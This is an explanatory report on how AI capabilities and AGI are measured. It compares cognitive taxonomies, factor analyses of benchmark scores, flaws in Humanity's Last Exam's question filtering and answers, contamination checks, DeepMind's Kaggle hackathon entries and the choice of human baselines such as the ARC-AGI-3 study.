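Burnell and colleagues based their list of abilities on research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, including experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. Such research can reveal divisions between abilities that test scores would not show. For example, some people with amnesia can learn a skill through practice but can't remember new facts, which suggests that the two kinds of learning are separate.

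Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Executive functions include planning, suppressing habitual responses and switching between tasks. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that use several basic faculties at once. To solve a problem, a system has to understand it, retrieve relevant knowledge, break the problem into parts, plan a series of actions and carry them out.

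| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A separate ability | Part of memory |
| Reading and writing | A separate ability | Divided between perception and generation |
| Mathematics | A separate ability | Divided between reasoning and problem solving |
| Reasoning about new problems | A separate ability | Reasoning and problem solving |
| Working memory | A separate ability | Part of executive functions |
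| Longer-term memory | Two abilities, storage and retrieval | Two faculties, learning and memory |
| Sight and hearing | Two abilities, which include producing images and speech | Perception, with production under generation |
| Speed | A separate ability | Not a faculty, but measured for every faculty |
| Metacognition | Not listed | A separate faculty |
| Attention | Part of reasoning and working memory | A separate faculty |
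| Social cognition | Spread over several abilities | A separate composite faculty |

Burnell and colleagues agree that speed matters, since a self-driving car must notice a hazard in time to avoid it. But speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, so they measure it separately from the ten faculties. Moving an unchanged model to faster chips might raise its total under Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, while only the speed measurements in its DeepMind profile would change.

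Metacognition includes a system's knowledge of its own limits and its ability to notice mistakes and estimate how likely it is to be right. If a system says it is 70% sure of each of a hundred answers, about seventy should be correct. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system makes things up, but not whether its confidence matches its accuracy. CHC theory has no broad ability for metacognition, which probably explains the omission, and it has none for attention either. Hendrycks and colleagues mention control of attention when they define reasoning and working memory, but Burnell and colleagues would test directly whether a system can stay focused, ignore distractions and still notice when something important changes.

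Both frameworks include social skills. Hendrycks and colleagues count empathy as common sense, recognising facial emotions as vision, and working out what other people believe as reasoning. For example, a system has to realise that a shopper carrying a can of crisps to the till doesn't know that the crisps are mouldy. Burnell and colleagues add cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception, though they note that the last two could count as harmful. Their broader list is better for testing social ability, because a system could correctly answer every question about what people believe and still negotiate badly.

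The two groups also disagree about what memory is. Burnell and colleagues think the distinction between short-term and long-term memory is a feature of human brains that may not apply to machines. They ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time, so Factotum, with its pasted-in notes, might do reasonably well on their memory tests. Hendrycks and colleagues treat such notes as a workaround that hides a missing ability.

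### The OECD's nine indicators

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, spent five years developing a third scheme, the AI Capability Indicators. According to the OECD (2025), 32 experts wrote the chapters of its technical report and another 25 reviewed them. Seven of the nine indicators cover mental abilities: vision; language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The other two, manipulation and robotic intelligence, cover physical abilities. Each indicator has a five-level scale leading towards full human equivalence.

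Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure cognitive ability rather than the quality of a system's sensors and limbs. The OECD includes them because it writes for policymakers, who also need to know what AI can do in physical workplaces such as warehouses and kitchens. In a follow-up paper that maps the indicators to occupations, the OECD (2026) found that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics and machine vision.

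Another difference is that Burnell and colleagues leave creativity off their list of faculties because people disagree about what counts as high-quality work, especially when the work is new. They test related abilities instead, such as producing a wide variety of ideas.

The OECD describes its indicators as a beta version and dates the ratings to November 2024 in its account of its methods. The ratings are now two years old and are a poor guide to current systems, but the categories and scales remain usable.

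### Whether machines have the same structure

All three schemes base their categories mainly on human abilities. To check whether machines show a similar structure, researchers have run factor analysis on benchmark scores, with models in place of people. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 language models' scores on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in these scores, which is more than the general factor, g, usually accounts for in people. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the models' general factor "achievement" rather than "intelligence", because it resembled crystallised knowledge and they found little evidence of fluid reasoning.

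Newer studies also find a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations (a model at a particular effort setting) from a July 2026 public leaderboard, all with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu kept a factor only if it captured more variation than the corresponding factor in 95% of random datasets of the same size. The first factor captured as much variation as 9.5 average benchmarks, above the threshold of 1.8. The second captured as much as 0.9, below its threshold of 1.6, so Zhu kept only the first.

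Other researchers have found more factors. In a 2023 study of 29 models, Ryan Burnell, who later led DeepMind's framework, and three colleagues found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Zhu cites a study of 60 models and 44 benchmarks that found eight. The number depends on the data and on the rule used to decide which factors to keep. None of these results matches the ten abilities in either framework.

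Models appear to have something like g but not the broad abilities below it, and this general factor may come from the way companies develop them. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, newer models tend to beat older ones at almost everything, which could make scores on different tests correlate. Krakauer points out that a set of models is not a natural population, because developers design each one to improve on its predecessors, train them on overlapping data and optimise them for known benchmarks.

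Krakauer removed the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models, and the main component's share fell from 90% to 77%. When Zhu did the same with the July leaderboard, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true change could be zero. Release date therefore explains at most part of the general factor. The rest might reflect general ability or the amount of computing power used in training.

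Krakauer also suggests that the general factor weakened when companies began training models specifically to reason. The factor's share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend. Zhu's later and much larger sample still has one dominant factor.

Benchmark scores may nevertheless have some structure that a model's average doesn't capture. Zhu tried to predict each model's score on a benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, the plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small, and when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well, the average did better than the three factors.

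More basically, factor analysis can only detect abilities in which the test takers differ. If every model forgets a word list between sessions, they all score zero, and those scores correlate with nothing, however important that kind of memory may be. A strong general factor among benchmarks therefore can't show that a high-scoring model has an ability the benchmarks don't test. Research on people has the same limitation. Practically every adult knows that an object still exists when it is out of sight, so comparing adults can't detect this ability, but a machine could lack it. That is a good reason for a taxonomy to draw on more than the correlations between people's test scores, and Burnell and colleagues include this ability in theirs.

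### Whether a human test means the same for a machine

Even if people and machines had the same factors, a human test might not measure the same ability in both. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving human tests to AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

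Their argument rests on a simple model of a test question:

X = α + λξ + ε

- X is the score on the question.
- ξ is the ability that the question is supposed to measure.
- λ is the loading, which determines how much the score rises with the ability.
- α is the score to expect when ξ is zero.
- ε is random error.

Test designers estimate α and λ from a sample of people, and the values may be wrong for test-takers outside that population. Repeating a list of digits backwards is a fair test of a person's working memory because the person has to hold the digits in mind. A language model has the digits in its input throughout, so it might succeed regardless of its working memory. In that case, λ would be close to zero and the score would not measure ξ.

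Sühr and colleagues therefore want evidence of measurement invariance before anyone compares people with machines. Measurement invariance means that test takers with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Researchers can check for it by fitting the equation separately to the scores of people and models, then comparing α and λ.

A model can get an average score similar to people's even if its answers don't depend on what the test asks. Personality tests, for example, ask people to rate statements from 1 to 5, and human averages on the main traits are often near the middle of the scale. Some statements are reversed, so agreeing with them lowers the score. If half the statements are reversed, a model that always answers 4 will average exactly 3, because its answers to the reversed statements are scored as 2, and it will appear to have an ordinary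 human personality.

Sühr and colleagues prefer tests designed for machines, based on how machines differ from one another. They don't yet offer one, and they list problems that researchers must solve first. It isn't clear whether a model corresponds to one person or to a whole population, since different instructions can make it answer very differently. It's also unclear what a representative sample of models would be. One leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) takes a more moderate position and offers 14 methodological considerations for researchers who give cognitive tests to language models.

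Hendrycks, Burnell and their respective colleagues concede much of this. Hendrycks and colleagues write that on-the-spot reasoning predicts people's performance on other tests but may not do so for AI. They therefore give all ten abilities equal weight and treat a reasoning puzzle as a test of reasoning only, not as a measure of overall intelligence. (Olawale Salaudeen is a co-author of both their paper and Sühr's.) Burnell and colleagues call their taxonomy "very much a starting point". They expect some human abilities to prove irrelevant to machines, and machines to develop abilities that don't fit the taxonomy. Some machines already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving through lidar, which measures distances with lasers. Burnell and colleagues also specify what a system should achieve rather than how, so a machine doesn't need a humanlike mind to pass.

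These replies work well if the lists are requirements. Someone who defines AGI as matching people can reasonably demand that a system remember last week's conversation, whether or not memory is a separate factor in machines. Psychologists also use a person's test score to infer that the person will succeed at other tasks. The replies don't justify making that inference about machines, which needs separate evidence. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still have to establish how a weakness in each faculty affects real-world performance.

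Zhu proposes two checks for a new benchmark meant to measure a distinct ability. The first is whether the benchmark separates from the general factor once a tester removes the effect of release date. The second is whether several factors from existing benchmarks predict scores on the new one better than a plain average does. A benchmark that fails both is probably just measuring general progress again. The second check only works if existing benchmarks already cover something related. To check a benchmark for memory over several days, a tester would need outside evidence, such as whether systems that score well also make fewer mistakes on week-long projects.

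## Collecting and checking questions from many contributors

In 2021, researchers at Google invited anyone to contribute tasks to the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark (BIG-bench). Contributors posted their tasks on the code-sharing site GitHub, where other people reviewed them in public, and anyone whose task was accepted became a co-author. In *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022), Srivastava and colleagues presented 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. The tasks include naming the film that a row of emoji represents and finding the chess move that gives checkmate.

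BIG-bench's organisers wanted tasks they believed were beyond the language models of the time, but models caught up quickly. Later in 2022, Suzgun and colleagues picked 23 tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater, and named the set BIG-Bench Hard. In the same paper, OpenAI's Codex model beat the average rater on 17 of the 23 when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step. By 2025 the best models scored close to full marks, and a team at Google DeepMind wrote a harder replacement for each task. BIG-bench is now mainly of historical interest, but later projects kept its open call and offer of authorship.

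### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Humanity's Last Exam added cash prizes and a much stricter filter. Its organisers and contributors describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI asked for original questions with one short, unambiguous answer that nobody could find with a quick web search. Contributors also had to supply a full solution to each question. The nearly 1,000 people whose questions were accepted were mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each, the next 500 earned $500 each, and the other contributors received only co-authorship.

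Before submitting a question, a contributor had to try it on several leading models. Questions with images went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. If the answer was a number or phrase, every model had to get it wrong. If the question was multiple choice, at most one model could get it right, because a model can guess. When four models guess at random among five options, the chance that all four miss is only 41%, so requiring every model to fail would have thrown out most of the questions that no model understood. Allowing one correct answer raises the chance that such a question passes to 82%.

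Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. These went to reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields. In the first round, one to three reviewers graded each question against a standard rubric and suggested improvements. Most contributors were academics with little practice in writing questions for machines, and the reviewers mainly helped them make the wording precise. About 6,000 questions remained after this round. In the second round, the organisers and reviewers they had trained approved the final questions one at a time. The organisers published 2,500 questions and kept a private set.

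After release, the organisers paid people to report errors and checked each report with the question's author where appropriate. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with a search engine, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. Late contributors sent in thousands more questions, which became a second private set.

This process samples academic knowledge unevenly. Mathematics makes up 41% of the public exam, while the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%. The organisers deliberately favoured mathematics to test deep reasoning, but a system could score 41% by correctly answering only the mathematics questions.

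### The bias from keeping only failed questions

GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam and o1 scored 8.0%. The organisers had used both models to reject questions, so low scores were partly inevitable. (The scores were above zero because a model that misses a question once may get it right the next time.)

A filter like this can make two equally good models look very different. Suppose models A and B each answer 600 out of 1,000 questions correctly, and 450 of those questions are the same. If the organisers keep only the 400 questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 37.5%, because B can answer 150 of them. Comparing a model used in the filter with a newer one could therefore exaggerate progress. This effect was probably modest for Humanity's Last Exam, because strong models of the time tended to fail the same questions. DeepSeek R1, which was about as strong as o1 but was not used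 in the filter, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions.

The filter has a worse effect on the quality of the answers. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer on file, and the models can solve 80% of the rest. A model that gives the true answer to a faulty question is marked wrong, so the filter keeps all 50.

| | Questions submitted | Questions that models fail |
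|---|---|---|
| Correct answer on file | 950 | 190 |
| Wrong answer on file | 50 | 50 |
| Share with a wrong answer | 5% | 21% |

The filter has quadrupled the error rate without adding any faulty questions, and a perfect system could score only 79%. Stronger models in the filter would raise the error rate further, leaving human reviewers more to catch. If the models could solve 95% of the sound questions, about half of the surviving questions would be faulty.

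Filtering out questions that models answer correctly also distorts measures of confidence. The organisers asked each model how sure it was of every answer, and GPT-4o's calibration error, roughly the typical gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, was 89 percentage points. Some of that is surely overconfidence, but filtering can make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. A model that is 90% sure of each of 1,000 answers and gets 900 right is perfectly calibrated, yet on the 100 questions it got wrong, it is 90% sure and never right. GPT-5's error of 50 points is better evidence of overconfidence, because GPT-5 did not exist when the organisers filtered the questions.

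### Wrong answers in chemistry and biology

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. One of its agents and independent experts compared the official answers with published research. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The verdict on the remaining 20% or so depended on how one read the question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

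In the Hacker News thread *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, the commenter Metacelsus quotes a question that asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson. Physicists first made this element in 2002, a few atoms at a time, and the atoms lasted less than a millisecond. Calculations suggest that a larger amount would be solid and fairly reactive, so a chemist could reasonably deny that oganesson is either noble or a gas. Several models had to answer a question wrongly before anyone would read it, and this question passes that filter if they give the ordinary answer, radon. Metacelsus concludes that contributors aimed for "gotchas" rather than depth, as one would expect with such a filter.

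The organisers already knew that the exam contained errors. Before release, they had recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. They then removed or revised questions with faults like those the students found, such as answers that depended on rounding, and repeated the exercise with another 200. They estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, though with a sample of 200 the true rate could easily be five points higher or lower. After the FutureHouse audit, they reported a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found disagreement on about 18%. The figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question.

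They gave three reasons for trusting the lower number:

- One reviewer may not know of a decades-old paper that settles the matter, so an audit needs several reviewers and a reply from the question's author.
- Some answers come from contributors' own experiments and don't appear in the literature.
- Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for proof that it was true.

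The first reason is sound and applies to any audit of specialist questions. The second creates a problem, because the organisers had asked for answers that experts in the field accept. If an answer rests on one contributor's unpublished experience, nobody else can tell whether the model or the contributor is wrong. The third can explain only part of the gap, because just 24% of the exam is multiple choice.

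Even the organisers' estimate implies about 385 disputed answers in the public exam. Some of these will be correct, but a system that always gave the best-supported answer might still score well below 100%. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions. The organisers plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when errors in the exam begin to limit models' scores.

Models were still well short of that point in 2025. Phan and colleagues expected that models could pass 50% by the end of that year. GPT-5 reached 25.3% in the organisers' tests, and in November 2025 Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without search or other tools. Both models are now several generations old, so the best current score is probably much higher. A score near 85% would be hard to interpret, because it could come from a system that can correctly answer almost every question on the exam or from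 one that has learned some of the disputed answers.

### Using reworded questions to detect contamination

Public questions can end up in training data even when everybody tries to keep them out. The BIG-bench organisers put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers could find and remove them. OpenAI still found that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data, so it left the benchmark out of the results in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The public questions of Humanity's Last Exam could also end up in training data, so its organisers list models released after the exam separately.

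A tester who can't inspect the training data can check for memorisation by changing the questions. Each of the three ways to do this catches a different kind of memorisation.

The mildest change is to reword a question without changing its answer. A model that understood the original should also answer the new version correctly, while one that had memorised the wording may not. The second is to change a detail that alters the answer. If the original question asks what 14 loaves cost at $3 each and the new one asks about 17 loaves, a model that still answers $42 has memorised the original answer. The third is to write new questions of the same type and difficulty. This takes the most work, but it catches models that have memorised how to solve particular problems as well as their answers.

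A lower score on the new version doesn't by itself show that the rewording mattered, because some of the change will be chance. If a model gets 80 of 100 original questions right and 60 of the reworded ones, the tester should look at the questions where the result changed. Perhaps 24 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. If the rewording made no difference, these 28 changes should divide about evenly, and a split as uneven as 24 to 4 would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 tries.

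A model may also do worse on reworded questions because the new wording is harder. A tester can check this by giving both versions to people, or to a model whose training ended before the questions were published. If these test takers do equally well on both versions but the suspect model does worse on the new one, contamination is the most likely explanation.

Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI used the third method in 2024. They wrote over a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, an older set of grade-school math word problems, and compared models' scores on the two sets. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but many of the strongest scored about the same on both. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions tended to have larger gaps. So contamination had raised some scores, but it could not explain why the best models were good at this kind of problem.

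A model trained on reworded copies of test questions might pass a rewording test, because it has already seen several versions of each question. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on such copies, and it scored about as well as GPT-4 on the original questions. Software that searches training data for matching strings of words did not catch the copies. Private questions avoid this problem as long as they stay private, but comparing a model's public and private scores on Humanity's Last Exam is informative only if the two sets are equally difficult.

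### What the review of 445 benchmarks recommends

Contamination is only one of the ways in which a score can mislead. When Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, their expert reviewers answered the same questions about each paper: what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers, and what evidence connected the scores to the ability. The weaknesses they found, such as contested definitions and missing statistics, led to eight recommendations:

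1. Define the phenomenon, and say which parts of it the benchmark covers.
2. Measure that phenomenon and as little else as possible. A reasoning test shouldn't depend on whether the model formats its answer correctly.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of the phenomenon, rather than whichever are easiest to collect.
4. If the benchmark reuses older questions, explain what their limitations are.
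5. Prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some questions private.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Study the errors that models make, since they may have a common cause that has nothing to do with the phenomenon.
8. Argue explicitly that the benchmark measures what it is meant to.

Humanity's Last Exam follows several of these recommendations. It keeps a set of private questions, reports a margin of error with each score, and states that a high score would not demonstrate AGI. It conflicts most with the third recommendation, because questions that a handful of models got wrong in 2024 can't represent expert knowledge as a whole, however many specialists wrote them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what fraction of an expert's knowledge a model has, though it matters little for tracking whether models are improving on hard questions.

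### DeepMind's hackathon

Another approach is to ask contributors for whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Kaggle staff argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) that sound evaluation needs a steady source of new tasks, which competitions can supply. Google DeepMind and Kaggle tried this with their $200,000 contest for tests of five neglected faculties. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to submit. Burnell and colleagues offered $10,000 to each of the top two entries in each of the five tracks, and $25,000 to each of the four best entries overall.

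Turn Bench, a set of simple games, won one of the two executive-function prizes. Its co-creator zxsimon describes the games in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may have to abandon the plan. In one game, Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this "a critical mistake" but kept building. In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures beat which others and notice when the rules change. Five human testers found these games trivial.

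Running the games was expensive, with eight variants, 100 scenarios of each and often more than 20 turns per game. To save money, the software awards a win in the farm games as soon as the model switches to the right strategy, because models that switch almost always go on to win. The score in those games therefore reflects the decision to switch and not the ability to carry out the new plan. zxsimon admits that there is no evidence yet that Turn Bench scores predict performance at real work, or that they would stay similar under different prompts.

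*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another executive-function entry, which asks models to schedule employees' shifts. A conventional program calculates the best possible schedule, and the model's attempt is scored from 0 to 100 against it. Models averaged 81.5 on small schedules, 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. The ranking also changed with size. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 97.7 to 88.1 on small schedules but lost by 31.2 to 47.6 on large ones, a reversal that a test with only one size would have missed. The entry also guards against contamination, since a program can generate new schedules whenever a tester needs them.

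The metacognition track produced *Prajna-Bench* (2026), on which the best of seven models scored 0.58, and GAUGE, which tests whether a model recognises its own uncertainty. GAUGE, by the company Eros GenAI, won one of the four grand prizes, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. The same opinion piece reports that Hacker News users accused another grand-prize winner of being obviously AI-generated, and complained that the contest could not tell machine-written filler from thoughtful human research. A benchmark can be sound even if a machine wrote its description, but the judges' approval is weak evidence that it is sound unless someone has also checked the tasks, answers and scoring.

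Benchmarks also need maintenance after the prizes are awarded. Nicholas Kang, who manages Kaggle's benchmark platform, estimates that more than ten new benchmarks appear every day (AI Engineer, 2026), and their leaderboards often stop covering new models once the authors turn to other research. DeepMind still uses the hackathon format, and in November 2026 it opened a $50,000 hackathon alongside Humanity's First Exam, a test of reliability on everyday questions (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

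### Specifying tasks instead of fixing questions

*A Definition of AGI* avoids many of these problems by not having a fixed set of questions, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider a broader and more robust approach. Their tasks come from a theory of human abilities, so nobody removed the ones that models could already do. One sample question is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Every leading model would have answered it correctly, so the filter for Humanity's Last Exam would have rejected it, but such knowledge makes up much of an educated adult's common sense. Another sample question is who the president of the United States is. The answer in a fixed dataset would eventually be wrong, but a tester working from the specification would use the current one.

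However, mistakes are harder to find when each tester writes new questions. FutureHouse could audit Humanity's Last Exam because its 2,500 questions and answers were public, and each correction improved the exam for every later user. Each tester's new questions contain new mistakes, which nobody can correct unless the tester publishes the questions with the result. A tester who expects a system to fail may also write harder questions than one who expects it to pass, without either breaking the rules.

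The shift-scheduling entry is a compromise between the two approaches. Its rules and scoring stay the same while the problems change, so two testers can use different problems of equal size and compare their results. This works when a program can generate the problems and check the answers, as it can for schedules, arithmetic or lists of words to remember. For tasks such as judging an essay or explaining a character's motives, somebody still has to write the questions and somebody else has to check them.

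## Choosing the people machines are compared with

A tester needs people's scores on the same questions before calling a system's result "human level". Whether the system reaches that level can depend on which people took the test.

Suppose 1,000 adults take a reasoning test. Of these, 200 left school before finishing upper secondary education, 500 finished it but have no degree, and 300 have a degree. A system takes the same test and outscores 180 of the early leavers, 280 of those who finished school but have no degree, and 80 of the graduates.

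| Reference group | People | Scored below the system | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1,000 | 540 | 54% |
| Adults with at least upper secondary education | 800 | 360 | 45% |
| Adults with a degree | 300 | 80 | 27% |

The system is above the median of all adults but below the median of adults who finished school, so "human level" has no clear meaning until the tester specifies the comparison group. The number of people matters too. With samples this large, the first two percentages have a margin of error of about three points. If only 100 adults had taken the test, the margin would be about ten points, and the tester couldn't distinguish either result from 50%.

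### The groups that researchers choose

Morris and colleagues compare systems with skilled adults, which makes sense for skills that most people lack. The median adult can't translate Hungarian at all, so even a terrible translator would beat most of the world's population. But the tester has to decide who counts as skilled. In chess, the skilled group could include everyone who knows the rules or only people who play in tournaments, and a system as good as the median tournament player would beat nearly everyone who merely knows the rules.

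Burnell and colleagues propose comparing machines with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education (a high school education in the United States). They want to cover the full range of human ability, but they also want to know how systems will do in real situations, which often require knowledge gained through schooling. They don't name a country, although the share of adults who finish school varies widely between countries.

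Hendrycks and colleagues define their well-educated adult in words rather than by testing a sample of people. Aguilera Briones still gives the definition a high mark for comparison because it specifies a precise group and draws on human tests with population norms. But Burnell and colleagues count the framework among those that lack robust comparisons with people.

Burnell and colleagues have the better case, because norms for a human test don't carry over to a task adapted from it. The Set Recall task requires recalling 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words after 48 hours. On a common clinical memory test, adults who hear 15 words once typically repeat six or seven of them immediately afterwards. They would do better with time to study the list, but many well-educated adults might still fail Set Recall. If so, a system could match a well-educated adult's memory and still not earn the point for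 the task.

Experts set a higher standard. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts average about 70% and leading models had already reached 85–88%. Comparing a machine with experts helps show whether it can assist with a particular kind of work, but it is a poor test of human-level generality because nobody is an expert in every field.

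Romero and colleagues also complain that AI researchers often test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. They would rather compare machines with the world's population. Since nobody can test a sample of everyone, they ask a language model to estimate a larger group's success rate on a question. They give the model the question, a smaller group's success rate on it, and descriptions of both groups.

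They checked this method on data where they knew the true rates. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS estimates also correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, while the smaller groups' unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83. The language model therefore seems to have made the estimates worse on the test with the most variation between countries, and an estimate for the whole world has to get that variation right.

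### DeepMind's protocol

Under Burnell and colleagues' protocol, people and machines get the same tasks, instructions (including any worked examples), answer format and tools. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the people must be able to search too.

Each person and each system gets a score for each of the ten faculties. The tester then calculates what percentage of the people the system outscores on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible results:

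- A system below the median on one or more faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks.
- A system above the median on all ten can match at least half of the sample, and will probably do well in many real-world settings.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They would want further scrutiny even of a system that reached the 99th percentile, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

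Most people in the sample would not score above the median on all ten faculties, because the people in the top half differ from one faculty to the next. If people's scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. The rest would have "significant cognitive weaknesses" by the same rule that is applied to the system.

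Requiring equal conditions can also change how models compare with people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested people and 20 AI models on 960 questions about images. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, they got 66.9% right, and 13 models beat them. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right, and six models beat them.

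Comparing people and machines under formally equal conditions may still be unfair. One of the benchmarks in the study, V\*, asks about small details in large images. Its creators reported a human score of about 99%, but Kang and colleagues' participants reached only 60.6%, even with unlimited time. The two scores come from different numbers of questions and different answer formats, but part of the gap may be due to the fixed size at which participants saw the images, which may have left some details too small to make out. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in on such images or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

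### The ARC-AGI-3 human study

The ARC Prize Foundation wanted its human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 to measure how people learn a game they have never seen. It couldn't use the results of people who played preview versions of the games online because, as its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains, some may have played anonymously before logging in.

It therefore tested members of the general public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants varied in age, income, education and occupation, but the foundation did not try to match the population of any country. Staff never mentioned ARC Prize or AI. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while *ARC-AGI-3*, dated six days later, reports 486.

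A session lasted 90 minutes, and people tried about nine games each. They received $115–140 for coming, plus $5 for every game they finished. Nobody explained the games' rules or goals. Participants had one attempt at each game and could restart the current level, but they couldn't return to levels they had completed. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30. A few people misunderstood the bonus and rushed through the games looking for easy ones, so the foundation excluded their sessions.

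The study recorded 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two people, out of about ten who tried it, finished every level. It revised or dropped the rest. The final benchmark has 135 games.

In the results ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. In 15 of the 25 games, most people who tried did not finish. The foundation made the private games harder than the public ones, so their completion rate may be lower.

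The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person could finish them all. Hard games can also qualify by chance. If only 10% of the public could finish a game, there would still be a 26% chance that at least two people in a random group of ten could finish it.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, a post on an AI forum, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measures to get the result it wanted. That is too harsh, since the foundation published its rules and much of its data. But the two percentages do measure different things. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, and the AI figure is a score for efficiency.

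### The median of those who finished

To score efficiency, the foundation compares the number of actions a system needed to complete a level with the number people needed. It first used the second-best person on each level as the baseline. In April 2026 it switched to the median person, because a single lucky run could influence the old baseline too much.

This median leaves out everyone who failed the level. Suppose ten people try a level. Four complete it, in 20, 30, 50 and 90 actions, and six give up. The median for the four finishers is 40 actions. There is no median number of actions for all ten, because more than half never finished. A system that completes the level in 60 actions is less efficient than the median finisher but does better than seven of the ten people.

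The revised technical report calls the new baseline the "upper-median best", a phrase that momom2 says "doesn't make sense". In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described it as the median among players who completed the level. The two descriptions are compatible. The upper median differs from the usual median only when an even number of players finish, because it is then the higher of the two middle results instead of their average. In the example it is 50 actions instead of 40, which is slightly easier for a machine to match. *VISTA* (2026), which tests an AI system on these games, also interprets the baseline as the upper median among people who completed the level.

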